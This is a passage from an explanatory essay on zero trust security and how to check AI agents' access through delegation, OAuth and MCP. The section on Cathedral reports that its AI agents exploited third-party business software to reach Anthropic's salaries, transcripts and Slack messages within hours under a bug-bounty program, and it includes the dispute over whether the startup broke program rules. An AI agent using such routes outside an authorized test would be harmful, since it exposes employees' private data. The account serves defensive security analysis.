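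Such programs are also harder to identify. Many zero trust systems check a person partly through their device and the device partly through the person, because a real employee with a second proof of identity is evidence that the laptop is genuine. Bobelin points out that a device without a user can be checked only through certificates and security chips, and may be open to cloning if the manufacturer implemented these badly. Scoring methods that compare a request with a person's habits don't suit such a device either. The Drift tokens stolen in 2025 gave intruders this sort of access, which programs used without anyone logging in.

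Maintenance is easy to overlook because it seems routine. When access software malfunctions on an employee's laptop, the vendor's support staff may need a log, which may contain credentials. Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* reports that researchers who examined three vendors' products gained access to a file server that held customers' logs and authentication material. No employee had requested anything from a protected application. The credentials were stored on a server with weaker protection than the applications they opened. Saltzer and Schroeder's second requirement, checking access in all phases of operation, covers maintenance for this reason.

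Emergencies also create routes around access checks. For example, if the login service fails on payday, an administrator might get into the payroll server with an account that exists only on that machine, so that salaries go out on time. If nobody changes the password afterwards, everyone who learned it that day can still get in, and the policy engine can neither detect nor block them. Google also keeps an emergency route, but it stores the keys offline and records what the engineer does.

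A company also gives purchased software access to its data. Its meeting tool needs the calendar, its recruiting tool needs salary offers, and its sales tool needs the customer list. Each product can add a decision point that the company's policy engine does not control.

### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup only a few months old, claimed to have entered the internal systems of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Yildirim (2026) recounts in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the Washington Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral wrote that its AI agents had exploited flaws in other companies' business software and, in less than 12 hours, had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cathedral was working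 under an Anthropic program that pays researchers who find security flaws.

Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputed its importance. It said the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

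In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that "we shut off their access the same day". Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. If this is accurate, monitoring shortened the agents' access but did not prevent it.

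*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connected third-party applications common and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

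Both companies have a stake in how people read this. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools to the US government and to businesses, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has a reputation for security to protect. The two accounts could still both be true, since Cathedral's agents could have failed for days against Anthropic's own software and then succeeded against a supplier's in half a day.

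These public accounts do not include the product's name or a description of the flaw, so it is unclear which check, if any, was missing. The product may have misidentified the agents. It may instead have identified them correctly but never checked which records they could open, which would be a failure of coverage. Or every check could have worked as configured, but somebody had given the product far more access to Anthropic's data than its job required.

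The accounts also don't show whether Anthropic had put these tools behind its own access checks. The case is good evidence that a well-defended company can be exposed through ordinary business software, but it provides little evidence about whether zero trust would have prevented the entry.

### Flaws in the guards themselves

Some accesses bypass the enforcement point, but researchers have also found flaws in the enforcement points that companies buy. Many companies have replaced their VPN with a zero trust network access product, which connects a user to particular applications instead of the whole network. The product usually consists of software on the laptop and a gateway in the vendor's cloud.

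The British security firm AmberWolf spent seven months examining zero trust products from Check Point, Netskope and Zscaler. David Cash and Richard Warren of AmberWolf presented the results in August 2025 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In their summary of the talk, *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), they wrote that the products inherit old VPN weaknesses and add new ones that come from running in the cloud.

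The Zscaler flaw was a failure to identify the source of a request. When an employee logs in, the company's login system sends Zscaler a signed message confirming that person's identity, but Zscaler's server did not verify the signature properly. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, credits Warren with the discovery. WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security center, lists its severity as 9.6. The center had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw on that government's networks. Microsoft's email service failed similarly in 2023, when it accepted messages signed with the wrong key.

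According to CISO2CISO, a security news site, Check Point's product contained fixed encryption keys that exposed customers' data through diagnostic logs, and Netskope's had flaws that crossed the boundary between customers. Mobile ID World's *Critical Zero Trust Security Flaws Exposed at DEF CON 33* lists impersonation of users across organisations among the findings. An employer can do little about such a flaw, because the product can misidentify a user even if the employer's own rules are perfect.

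Cash and Warren also bypassed checks on a device's condition and reached content that the products were supposed to block. They found that installing a product had made a laptop easier to take over, because it gave someone with an ordinary account ways to gain greater control of the laptop.

Forrester, which had published Kindervag's 2010 report, answered that the researchers had found serious flaws but that "total bust" was overblown. The flaws were similar to those found in other software, and defects in a product do not show that the design behind it is wrong. A company that also limits each person's privileges and divides its network should be able to contain the damage when one control fails.

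That defense is sound for the principle, but it is less reassuring to a company that sends every request through one product it has bought. Forrester concedes that flaws in such a product matter more than flaws in most software, because it guards many resources at once, and that they reveal "lingering implicit trust" in the systems that enforce the rules. The reference monitor, the ideal version of an access check, was supposed to be small enough for people to analyse completely. A commercial product with laptop software, cloud gateways and links to many login systems is far from small enough for that.

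When the product is a cloud service, one flaw may expose thousands of customers at once. Forrester agreed that an attack on that scale would have been possible, although AmberWolf did not carry one out. But the vendor can also repair the flaw for every customer at once. Zscaler fixed its flaw on the day AmberWolf reported it, and quickly fixed it again when it briefly returned several days later. If the equipment had been on customers' own premises, hundreds or thousands of organisations would each have had to install the repair.

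### Do companies with zero trust have fewer breaches?

Probably the best-known figures come from IBM, which sells security products and services. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* covered 550 organisations. Those that had deployed zero trust lost an average of $4.15 million in a breach, and those that had not lost $5.10 million. The difference is large, but every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures cannot show whether zero trust makes one less likely.

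Comparing the average cost of a breach at companies with and without zero trust might understate any benefit. If zero trust stopped most small breaches but few large ones, the remaining breaches would cost more on average, and the companies using it would look worse in the comparison.

Selection is the larger problem. Companies choose whether to adopt zero trust, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their breaches. In an imaginary group of 1,000 companies, half are well run and half are badly run. Each year, 10% of the well-run companies and 30% of the badly run ones have a breach. If 400 of the well-run companies and 100 of the badly run ones adopt zero trust, and it has no effect, 14% of adopters will have a breach each year, compared with 26% of the rest.

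| Group | Well run | Badly run | Breaches a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zero trust | 400 | 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 14% |
| Without zero trust | 100 | 400 | 10 + 120 = 130 | 26% |

Companies with zero trust have just over half the breach rate of the others, but all of the difference comes from which companies chose to adopt it. A vendor could honestly publish the last column. A researcher could correct for this by comparing well-run companies only with one another, but would need a good measure of how well a company is run. Budget and the number of security staff are only partial measures.

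Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Google appears to have started BeyondCorp because of a serious intrusion, and Gambo and Almulhem suggest that attacks such as those on SolarWinds in 2020 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021 pushed other organisations toward zero trust. If companies adopt zero trust because attackers are already interested in them, they may go on having more breaches than average even if it helps. A company that starts logging all its internal traffic will also notice intrusions it would once have missed, so its recorded breaches could rise while the actual number falls.

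Comparing a company's breaches before and after it adopted zero trust avoids some of these difficulties but introduces others. Many organisations adopted it while sending staff home during the pandemic and moving their systems to the cloud. Gambo and Almulhem list remote work and the move to the cloud among the likely reasons for the surge in research after 2020, when the number of publications nearly doubled each year. A change in a company's breaches over that period could come from zero trust, remote work or the move to the cloud.

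Gartner found that 56% of surveyed organisations were pursuing zero trust mainly because others cite it as best practice. Of those that had implemented it, 79% had metrics for their progress, and 89% of that group, or about 70% of all implementers, had metrics for risk. Organisations may therefore hold some of the missing evidence, but Gartner published only the share that measure risk, not how much their risk fell.

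Academic researchers have mostly studied other questions about zero trust. Gambo and Almulhem followed a standard procedure to choose and screen studies from 2016 to 2025, which they reviewed to learn where people apply zero trust, what makes it hard to adopt, and which newer technologies support it. They did not ask whether adopters have fewer or smaller breaches, so their review could have given little attention to a study of that question even if one existed.

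Gambo and Almulhem nonetheless credit zero trust in their introduction with improving an organisation's security as a whole. The argument is based on the system's design. If it checks people continuously and guards each resource separately, an intruder should have less room to move. This is plausible and is the strongest reason to think zero trust helps, but it assumes that companies build the system as described. Gambo and Almulhem contrast zero trust with deciding access once for a whole session. However, NIST's third tenet permits granting access per session, and many companies apply zero trust to only half their environment.

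A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, but it would have to be large, and half the companies would have to agree to delay adopting zero trust. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious breach each year and zero trust cuts this to 5%. Researchers would need to follow about 430 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If zero trust cut the rate only to 8%, they would need about 3,200 in each group.

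A large company could learn something from its own rollout by choosing at random which departments move first. Google's rollout would not have worked as such an experiment because it moved laptops whose traffic already complied with the new rules. Their owners may have had simpler and safer habits than the engineers whose laptops had not yet moved.

Researchers could also track how far malicious software can move sideways through a network, as the Gartner analyst Watts suggested, because this can be measured more often than breaches occur. A company could pick 100 laptops at random, count how many other machines each can reach, and repeat the count after the change. If the typical number fell from 600 to 12, an intruder could reach far fewer machines. The company would know this within weeks, without waiting for an attack, but the count would not detect an intruder who used a valid login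 to take data from one of the remaining 12.

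## Is zero trust a revival or a new name for existing practice?

Reducing the number of machines each laptop can reach helps a company whether or not the idea is new. Arguments about zero trust often fail to separate three claims: that the idea is new, that the design satisfies the 1975 principle of complete mediation, and that companies build what the design describes. The evidence for each is different, and a good argument against one may not weaken the others.

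### The parts that already existed

Much of the case for calling zero trust a new name for existing practice comes from NIST. In its 2020 guidance, Rose and colleagues wrote that the concept was older than the term and that many organisations already had elements of it. They described zero trust as an evolution of current security strategies and thought it a misconception that the two were incompatible. The Open Group, the Jericho Forum's parent organisation, also describes zero trust as a combination of existing investments and new capabilities.

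NIST also borrowed the names of the main components from XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard for writing access rules and requesting decisions. XACML had a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point by 2005, and Rose and colleagues credit it in a footnote. Suppose Maria, the payroll clerk, asks for a salary record. The enforcement point sends the decision point a description of her, the record, the action and circumstances such as the time of day. The decision point checks this against the rules and permits or denies the request. An application could do this for every record, which is finer control than any of the four deployment models in the NIST text provides.

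Kerberos is older still. MIT developed it in the 1980s for a campus network on which anyone might be listening. Jerome Saltzer, co-author of the 1975 paper, was technical director of the project that developed it. A user logs in once and receives a ticket for requesting other tickets. When Maria wants to use a file server, her software must request a ticket for that particular server, even if she is already on the campus network. It then presents the ticket with a fresh message, encrypted with a temporary key, to prove that she is the ticket's rightful holder.

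*Random Thoughts on Zero-Trust Architecture* (2023), a post on the networking blog ipSpace.net, cites Kerberos for this reason. Its author "couldn't find anything new" in NIST's documents, and says that experienced security staff at a Swiss round table quickly expressed similar doubts.

A reader of the post added the example of Novell, whose NetWare software ran many office file servers in the 1990s. At first, a NetWare server authenticated a user once and then accepted whatever the headers of later packets contained. After some attacks, Novell added digital signatures to the packets. The reader considered this zero trust already, writing that "just the marketing term was not invented yet". The signatures are a good example of the third 1975 requirement, reliable identification of the source. But a signature shows only who sent a packet, not whether the sender's computer is healthy or whether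 the sender should still have access.

Vendors made it more plausible that zero trust was a new name for existing practice. Rose and colleagues found in 2020 that the industry had not settled on one set of terms, so a firm could put the new label on remote access or login software it already sold, and a buyer would have had trouble objecting. In *Demystifying Zero Trust* (2023), the cryptographer Bart Preneel called zero trust a "rather vague concept around mediated access" and listed what different businesses meant by it: networking for Cisco, protection against identity threats for the security firm CrowdStrike, and fraud detection for banks.

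Char Sample and colleagues complain that vendors advertise products as zero trust architecture when a product can at best support some of the architecture's components. The academic study *A critical analysis of Zero Trust Architecture (ZTA)* finds that industry publications are generally vague about technical details and "ignore past security knowledge".

### What changed

Earlier systems such as Kerberos lack much of what zero trust requires. A Kerberos ticket identifies Maria but contains nothing about the condition of her laptop, so a server will accept it from an infected machine. Tickets commonly last for hours, and the file server does not normally check with the login system whether she has changed jobs. Kerberos also leaves each service to decide what she may do there.

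XACML can handle rules about a device's condition, but only if another system supplies the facts. At Google, the device inventory supplied them. XACML also describes how to request a decision, but not how to cut off a connection when the decision changes. In NIST's design, the policy administrator cuts off the connection, which is a reason to have one despite KuppingerCole's objection.

The strongest argument for calling zero trust a revival is that it changes where and when access is checked. According to Rose and colleagues, earlier US federal programs also aimed to restrict data to authorized people, but the technology of the time limited them to mostly static rules, which agencies enforced at a few large "choke points". Zero trust moves enforcement closer to each resource and allows the access decision to change from one request to the next. When Google blocked out-of-date copies of Chrome,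 an engineer could have access at 10:00 and lose it by 10:30 with the same job, password and laptop, whereas a Kerberos ticket issued that morning would still have worked.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 text does not cover checking the user's device. Most users then typed at terminals that had little software to infect, and the computer that needed protection also ran the checks. On a laptop, malicious software can send requests in Maria's name. The laptop's condition is therefore evidence about who is really making a request, so checking it falls under the third requirement.

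*SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of research on secure defaults, supports the revival view. It concludes that zero trust strengthens two of the 1975 principles, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. Under fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. One paper in the review, for instance, describes a network that refuses every request unless it passes a test for unusual behaviour.

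However, the support for this conclusion is thin. Ruohonen searched two digital libraries for papers about safe or secure defaults, and only three of the 148 that qualified built on zero trust. The conclusion is also based on how those three papers describe their designs, and not on tests of what the designs check. Those descriptions are reasonable evidence that the stated aims of zero trust match the principle.

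"Revival" also suggests that somebody went back to the old text, and there is little sign of that. The NIST guidance does not list Saltzer and Schroeder in its references. Only two of Ruohonen's 148 papers cited them, though all the papers concerned an idea that goes back to their work. Ruohonen suggests that the 1975 paper may be less well known than people assume, or so familiar that nobody bothers to cite it. Engineers seem to have returned to complete mediation because perimeters kept failing, without setting out to revive it.

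The idea is therefore not new, and most of its parts are old as well. The newer achievement was combining those parts, adding current device information and rules that a central team can change in minutes, and running the combined system across a whole company.

### Can a company reach zero trust at all?

Virgil Gligor, a computer security professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the design on different grounds in *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (2022). He defines trust as believing, without evidence, that a system has some security property. Zero trust would then mean fully justifying every belief about a system's security properties. *Zero Trust in Zero Trust*, SoS-VO's summary of his technical report, says a company would have to prove all the security properties of its network with absolute certainty to meet this standard.

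Gligor considers this impractical in general because of the cost, and impossible for some devices, such as a "black box" that nobody can open and inspect. Many laptop parts, such as the disk and the network card, have a small processor that runs its own software, called firmware. Suppose a company wants to know whether an attacker has altered the firmware in Maria's disk. To read the disk's memory, the company has to run that same firmware, which the attacker may have changed to hide the alteration.

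The company can send the device a challenge instead. Clean firmware should return the right answer within a certain time, and altered firmware will probably get it wrong or take too long. If the chance that altered firmware passes is one in a million, a second independent challenge reduces it to one in a trillion, but no finite number of challenges brings it to zero. The company also has to rely on a remembered decision, because it uses the device many times after it passes.

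Watching the device's traffic does not reliably show whether it is infected either. An infected device that contacts the attacker very rarely and hides its messages inside ordinary data will probably escape notice.

This argument defeats the name "zero trust" if it is taken literally, but the NIST text aims only to minimize uncertainty. Preneel also told his audience that "zero trust does not mean zero trust", and listed what a company must still rely on: hardware, software, suppliers, administrators, the login server and the access proxy itself. Singer and Bishop, in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, argue that vulnerabilities stem from relationships of trust. On that view, a company gains by reducing its trust relationships, even if it can't eliminate them.

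A rough calculation shows how much can survive Gligor's argument. Suppose a company has 200 internal servers, and ten of its laptops have altered firmware that no test will ever find. On a flat network inside a perimeter, each of the ten can try to connect to all 200 servers, which gives 2,000 possible connections. If each employee needs only five servers and enforcement points block the rest, there are 50. The device checks have failed completely in this example, and the company has still closed 97.5% of the routes. (If one of the ten laptops is Maria's, the payroll database is among the 50.)

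The argument also applies to every alternative to zero trust. A firewall runs on hardware that nobody can fully inspect, and so did the time-sharing computers of 1975. The argument is a reason to doubt any "foolproof" identification of a request's source, but not to prefer the perimeter model.

Some of Gligor's other objections to the design are more serious. He points out that making trust zones smaller is not the same as reducing trust, because zones can depend on one another in ways the architecture does not define. In NIST's sandbox model, for example, applications run in sealed compartments on a laptop. If the compartments share drivers (the programs that operate the laptop's hardware), an attack on a driver can spread from one compartment to another. Giving each compartment its own driver does not necessarily help, because on some older hardware one device can send data directly to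 another without a permission check. A malicious driver in one compartment can then use its device to reach another compartment.

Gligor adds that attacks between zones can grow with the square of the number of zones. If an attack can go from any zone to any other, *n* zones have *n*(*n* − 1) directions of attack, or 2 for two zones and 90 for ten. This count overstates the added danger, because before the split the same programs could attack one another unchecked inside a single zone. But it does mean that a company cannot judge its progress by counting zones and has to find out what they still share.

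Zones can also grow without the company doing anything. When a supplier sends an update for a laptop's operating system or firmware, the company relies on everyone who could have tampered with that update. Preneel's example is the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders used the supply chain to reach more than 18,000 organisations. An enforcement point that correctly identified the supplier would not have stopped such an update.

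Gligor argues that companies should accept that some beliefs will stay unproven, and should make betrayal less likely and less damaging through audits, punishment, insurance and recovery plans. He faults zero trust for not requiring this, but credits it with better login methods, with replacing the single VPN perimeter with access to particular resources, and with dividing networks into small segments. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse (2025), in *TrustZero*, accept his conclusion that trust cannot be completely eliminated, and propose a zero trust system of their own.

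### The five requirements, side by side

Zero trust designs differ in which requirements of complete mediation they satisfy. The table compares the perimeter model, BeyondCorp, the NIST text and an ordinary company's deployment. Nobody has measured a typical deployment, so the last column assumes a company that has put about half its systems behind a purchased gateway and accepts each access token for an hour. Half is at the upper end of what Gartner found to be typical, and an hour is the longest token lifetime that NIST's draft generally recommended.

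| Requirement (1975) | Perimeter model | BeyondCorp | SP 800-207 as written | Typical deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every access | No: the firewall checks only traffic that crosses the network's edge. | Largely: the proxy checks every web request, but applications must check individual records. | Partly: business traffic must pass an enforcement point, but one check can cover a session. | Partly: half the systems are not behind the gateway. |
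| Check in all phases of operation | No: restoring or repairing a server inside the network does not involve the firewall. | Partly: engineers have planned repair routes that bypass the proxy. | Left open: each company decides what happens when the policy engine is unreachable. | Weak: emergency accounts and support staff often have ways around the gateway. |
| Identify the source reliably | Weak: the firewall mostly goes by network address, which an attacker can copy. | Strong: the user gives two proofs and the laptop a certificate, though malware can exploit both. | Fairly strong: it calls for checks on user and device, but companies set the strictness. | Mixed: staff may log in securely, but a stolen bearer token works for anyone. |
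| Be skeptical of remembered decisions | No: a place on the network works as a permission that never expires. | Largely: the engine decides again on each web request, but not during remote desktop sessions. | Partly: it warns against relying on one login, but accepts a recent evaluation of trust. | Weak: an application may accept a token for an hour without asking again. |
| Update them when authority changes | No: the firewall does not react when someone changes jobs. | Largely: most device changes reach the gateways within a second, but some data lags. | Possible: the policy administrator can end a session, but the text sets no deadline. | Slow: old permissions can last an hour, or longer where decision points do not share changes. |

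Every other approach in the table improves on the perimeter model in at least four rows, which is hard to explain if zero trust is only a new name. It is harder to argue that any of them fully satisfies the principle of complete mediation, though BeyondCorp comes closest.

The second row is weak throughout because every design leaves some way around its checks for repairs and emergencies. A healthcare paper in Ruohonen's review describes a similar problem, where staff sometimes must bypass access controls to save a patient's life.

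### From the design to the deployment

The claim that companies build what the design describes is the weakest of the three, often because they haven't done the tedious preparatory work. Michele Chubirka, quoted in *Random Thoughts on Zero-Trust Architecture*, says a company first needs one authoritative record of its people's identities, labels that show how sensitive its data are, and a risk level for each application. Without all of these, she says, it is doing "mobile device management, not Zero Trust". She finds that hardly anyone believes this preparation matters, and that many organisations still lack even the identity record.

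The post's author is more pessimistic. In the author's experience, every earlier project that tried to list a company's applications, the connections between them and the people who should have access failed. A company with 300 applications and 40 kinds of job has 12,000 combinations to decide on, even without considering the condition of a laptop or the sensitivity of a particular record. If nobody knows whether the sales team should be able to open the supplier database, the policy engine cannot determine it, and an administrator under pressure will probably let them in.

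Other companies already do most of what zero trust requires. The same author met someone from a software firm that sets up all its systems through automated, written instructions. The firm could derive the list of applications and connections from those instructions, and it probably authenticated users inside each application too. Zero trust looked like an obvious step for this firm, and the only obstacle had been the vendors' vague explanations. The author writes that end-to-end encryption and a check on every request are fairly easy for web applications but close to impossible for many older systems. A firm like this one might fairly say that zero trust renamed what it was doing, but a bank with forty-year-old software could not.

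Google's system, the best example, is also hard to copy. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse complain that Google's public accounts are too general for researchers to reproduce it. Their own design, TrustZero, shows how broadly the zero trust label can be applied. Each server that has a satisfactory exchange with a user signs the user's public key, and the user collects these signatures in a "trust token" to show to other servers. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse present the identity and its endorsements as non-revocable. A server can decline to renew its signature or refuse a request, but the earlier endorsement stays in circulation, whereas complete mediation requires remembered decisions to be updated.

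Defenders of zero trust answer that poor products and half-finished projects do not discredit the design. Forrester made this argument about the flawed gateways, and SC Media's *In defense of zero trust network architecture* calls it a mistake to dismiss the whole approach, which it says is very effective "when done right". But if every failure counts as bad implementation, no evidence could count against the design, and a design that few organisations manage to carry out has a practical fault. NIST also sets no minimum for its tenets, so a company can fall far short of them without failing any test.

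A buyer who suspects that a product is an old VPN with a new label can test it in an afternoon. The buyer creates a test account for a payroll clerk, logs in and opens a salary record. An administrator then moves the account to the sales department while the buyer keeps requesting salary records and notes when the product starts refusing them. In another session, the buyer turns off the laptop's disk encryption and checks whether access changes. A relabeled VPN will probably let both sessions run until someone logs out.

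## How can an AI agent's access to internal resources be checked?

The afternoon test with a payroll clerk's account assumes a person at the keyboard, who makes a few requests a minute and rarely changes jobs. With an AI agent, a person sets a goal, such as clearing the morning's complaints, and the model chooses the steps, often reading the result of one before deciding on the next. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how a company can give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. An agent may also exist for only a few minutes, hand parts of its work to other agents, and act for a person who is not watching.

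Agents also make requests faster than people do, which makes remembered access decisions more dangerous. A one-hour token stays valid for an average of 30 minutes after its holder loses authority. In that time, a person who makes three requests a minute can make 90, while an agent that makes ten a second can make 18,000.

| Token lifetime | Mean revocation delay | Requests by a person | Requests by an agent |
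|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 minutes | 90 | 18,000 |
| Five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 7 or 8 | 1,500 |
| 18 seconds | 9 seconds | Fewer than 1 | 90 |

To hold the agent to 90 requests, the company would need tokens that last 18 seconds. Each token would still cover 180 requests, as many as a one-hour token covers for a person, so the login system would do no more work per request than it does now. It would have to be very reliable, though, because an 18-second outage would stop every agent.

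Many companies fall far short of this. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which a group of identity specialists wrote in March, recommends that tokens for most agent tasks expire within minutes. Members of the group had found live systems that stored four-month tokens for agents. If nobody could cancel such a token, it would keep working for an average of two months after the agent's access should have ended, and an agent that ran continuously would make about 52 million requests in that time.

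Short-lived agents also leave credentials behind. An agent that finishes its work in four minutes leaves a one-hour token that is still valid for 56 minutes, and perhaps a refresh token that can be used to get more tokens.

### A refund with a borrowed password

Suppose Daniel works in customer support for an online shop that owes a customer $40 for a kettle that arrived broken. Daniel's account lets him refund up to $500 on an order, read every customer's record and change delivery addresses. He wants an AI agent to help with complaints, and the quickest way to set it up is to give it his username and password.

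The agent logs in as Daniel, finds the order and issues the refund. The refund system accepts it because the password is correct and the amount is within Daniel's limit. Even if the system repeated the permission check on every request, as complete mediation requires, it would be checking Daniel's authority rather than the agent's. It would therefore also accept a $400 refund that the agent issued because it misread the complaint.

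The log then shows that Daniel refunded $400. The OpenID Foundation group wrote that in such a case, investigators cannot tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. Its members reported that insurance companies had agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms had assistants that used partners' credentials to read email and files about planned mergers.

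Sharing the password also weakens the shop's other defenses. Software that looks for hijacked accounts compares activity with a person's usual pattern, but Daniel's account now mixes his activity with the agent's. The agent may open 300 orders in a minute, while Daniel would open two. If the security team sets the software to ignore such bursts, it will also miss a thief who uses Daniel's password to open 300 orders a minute. And if the agent starts misbehaving, the shop can stop it only by locking Daniel out too.

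### The same refund with delegated authority

In a better version, the agent has its own identity and a limited part of Daniel's authority, an arrangement called delegation. Following the OpenID group's recommendations, the refund could go like this:

1. The shop registers the refund agent and lists the tools it may use.
2. When the agent starts, the shop's systems check which program is running and issue it a short-lived digital identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving such identities to running programs, or "workloads". Nobody has to store a password for the agent.
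3. Daniel logs in as himself and gives the agent the complaint. The login service asks him whether the agent may refund up to $40 on this order, and he agrees. This step uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without learning that person's password.
4. The login service issues a five-minute access token that identifies both Daniel and the agent. Only the shop's gateway accepts it.
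5. The agent asks the gateway to call the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount. The gateway confirms the agent's identity and asks the policy decision point whether this agent, acting for Daniel, may make this refund.
6. If the answer is yes, the gateway obtains a second token that covers only this refund. Only the refund service accepts it.
7. The refund service compares the token with the request and pays the customer.
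8. The gateway and the refund service record the decision under both names.

The agent may take an action only if every applicable permission allows it. If Daniel may refund up to $500, the shop caps its refund agents at $100, and Daniel has approved $40, the agent can refund at most $40. An attempt to refund $400 fails even though Daniel could have made that refund himself.

A narrow permission also limits the damage an agent can do, however fast it works, whereas a short token lifetime only limits the number of attempts. Suppose the shop dismisses Daniel just after step 4. The agent's token might work for almost five more minutes, long enough for nearly 3,000 requests. But the token covers only one refund of $40, so the shop loses at most that amount, provided that the refund service refuses to pay the same refund twice.

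The log should let an investigator reconstruct all this. The OpenID Foundation group wants the log to record who issued the authority, which agent received it and for which person, what it covered, when it was valid, how each step reduced it, and what the final check decided. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can cancel the agent's identity while Daniel keeps working.

Overlapping permissions are harder to work out when an agent serves several people. An agent in a chat channel might take instructions from twelve employees, only three of whom are allowed to see salaries. If it uses only the permissions all twelve share, it can't help the three with salary questions. If it uses everyone's permissions combined, the other nine can read salaries by asking it. The OpenID group found that current frameworks cannot represent this situation.

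The agent's identity in step 2 is also less informative than a person's. It can establish which program is running, but the program's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. If somebody changes the refund agent's instructions from "check the photograph of the damage" to "believe the customer", the agent will behave very differently but its identity will stay the same. The group recommends that an agent's identity include both its software and its instructions, but no standard yet provides for this.

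A gateway must also be able to read the agent's traffic. The group found that inspection tools designed for ordinary web requests fail when a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic. The agent's calls then pass through unexamined, which leaves a gap in coverage, and coverage is the first of the 1975 requirements.

### Three additions to OAuth's permissions

Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "refunds:write". This label lets the agent issue refunds but can't specify an order number or a limit of $40. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let the agent's software include details such as the kind of action, the object and the amount when it asks for permission. Step 3 depends on this extension or something similar.

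Transaction Tokens are meant for requests that pass through a chain of programs. Suppose the refund agent has a second agent examine the photograph, and the second agent has a third look up the price of the kettle. Without a record of the chain, the price service may be able to tell only that the request came from the third agent, not that it began with Daniel. A Transaction Token carries that information from one program to the next. It should also help each program pass on less authority than it received, so that the agent looking up prices cannot issue refunds. The OpenID Foundation group noted in March that few systems had implemented the specification.

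AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the query in step 5. The gateway sends the decision point the requester's identity, the action, the object and the circumstances, and the decision point returns an answer. XACML offered much the same exchange twenty years ago. A company may have separate gateways for agents, employees and cloud services, and a common format would let them all consult the same decision point. That would avoid the trouble NIST's laboratory had with decision points that did not share information.

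All three improve the description of a permission, but none makes a program check it, so the shop still needs an enforcement point that every refund must pass through.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and using outside tools and data. The shop would put its refund tool on an MCP server, and the agent's software would be an MCP client. Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the current version, dated July 28, and reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits.

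The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules on access. When the agent's first request arrives without a token, the server refuses it and points the client to a document that identifies the right login service. The client opens that service in Daniel's browser, Daniel approves, and the client receives a token. The client must specify in advance which server the token is for.

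From then on, the client must include the token in every web request. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server, and reject any other. Otherwise, a token stolen from the shop's calendar tool might also work for refunds. The server also must not pass the client's token on. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that needs another service, such as a payment provider, must get a separate token for it.

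These rules are stricter than many companies' practice, but a server can receive a token with every request without making a new access decision each time. It can comply by checking only the token's signature, audience and expiry time, so the decision may be as old as the token. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that admits anyone can still comply with the protocol. Local MCP servers, which run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the client, should not follow the authorization rules for web connections. They instead take their credentials from the computer's settings, where other programs may be able to read them.

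An agent can request more permissions when its token doesn't cover an operation. If its token lets it read orders and it tries to issue a refund, the server can return an insufficient-scope error that lists the permissions required. The client should then request a new token that covers both the old and new permissions, so that it keeps the access it still needs. However, permissions accumulate this way. An agent that reads orders in the morning, issues a refund at noon and changes an address in the afternoon may end the day able to do all three, although each task needed only one or two. A company could limit this by starting each task with a new token that has minimal permissions.

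The July version removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now stands alone and includes the client's name and version. Soria Parra and Delimarsky presented this mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to scale. For the purposes of complete mediation, a session still exists, because the token records an earlier decision. The client also supplies its own name, so the server should not treat that name as proof of identity.

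A more useful change for access control is that each web request must now name the tool in its header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. The gateway can therefore block the refund tool for one agent and allow it for another with little processing. But the header does not contain the refund amount. To tell a $40 refund from a $400 one, the gateway has to read the message or leave that check to the refund service, much as Google's proxy left checks on individual records to each application.

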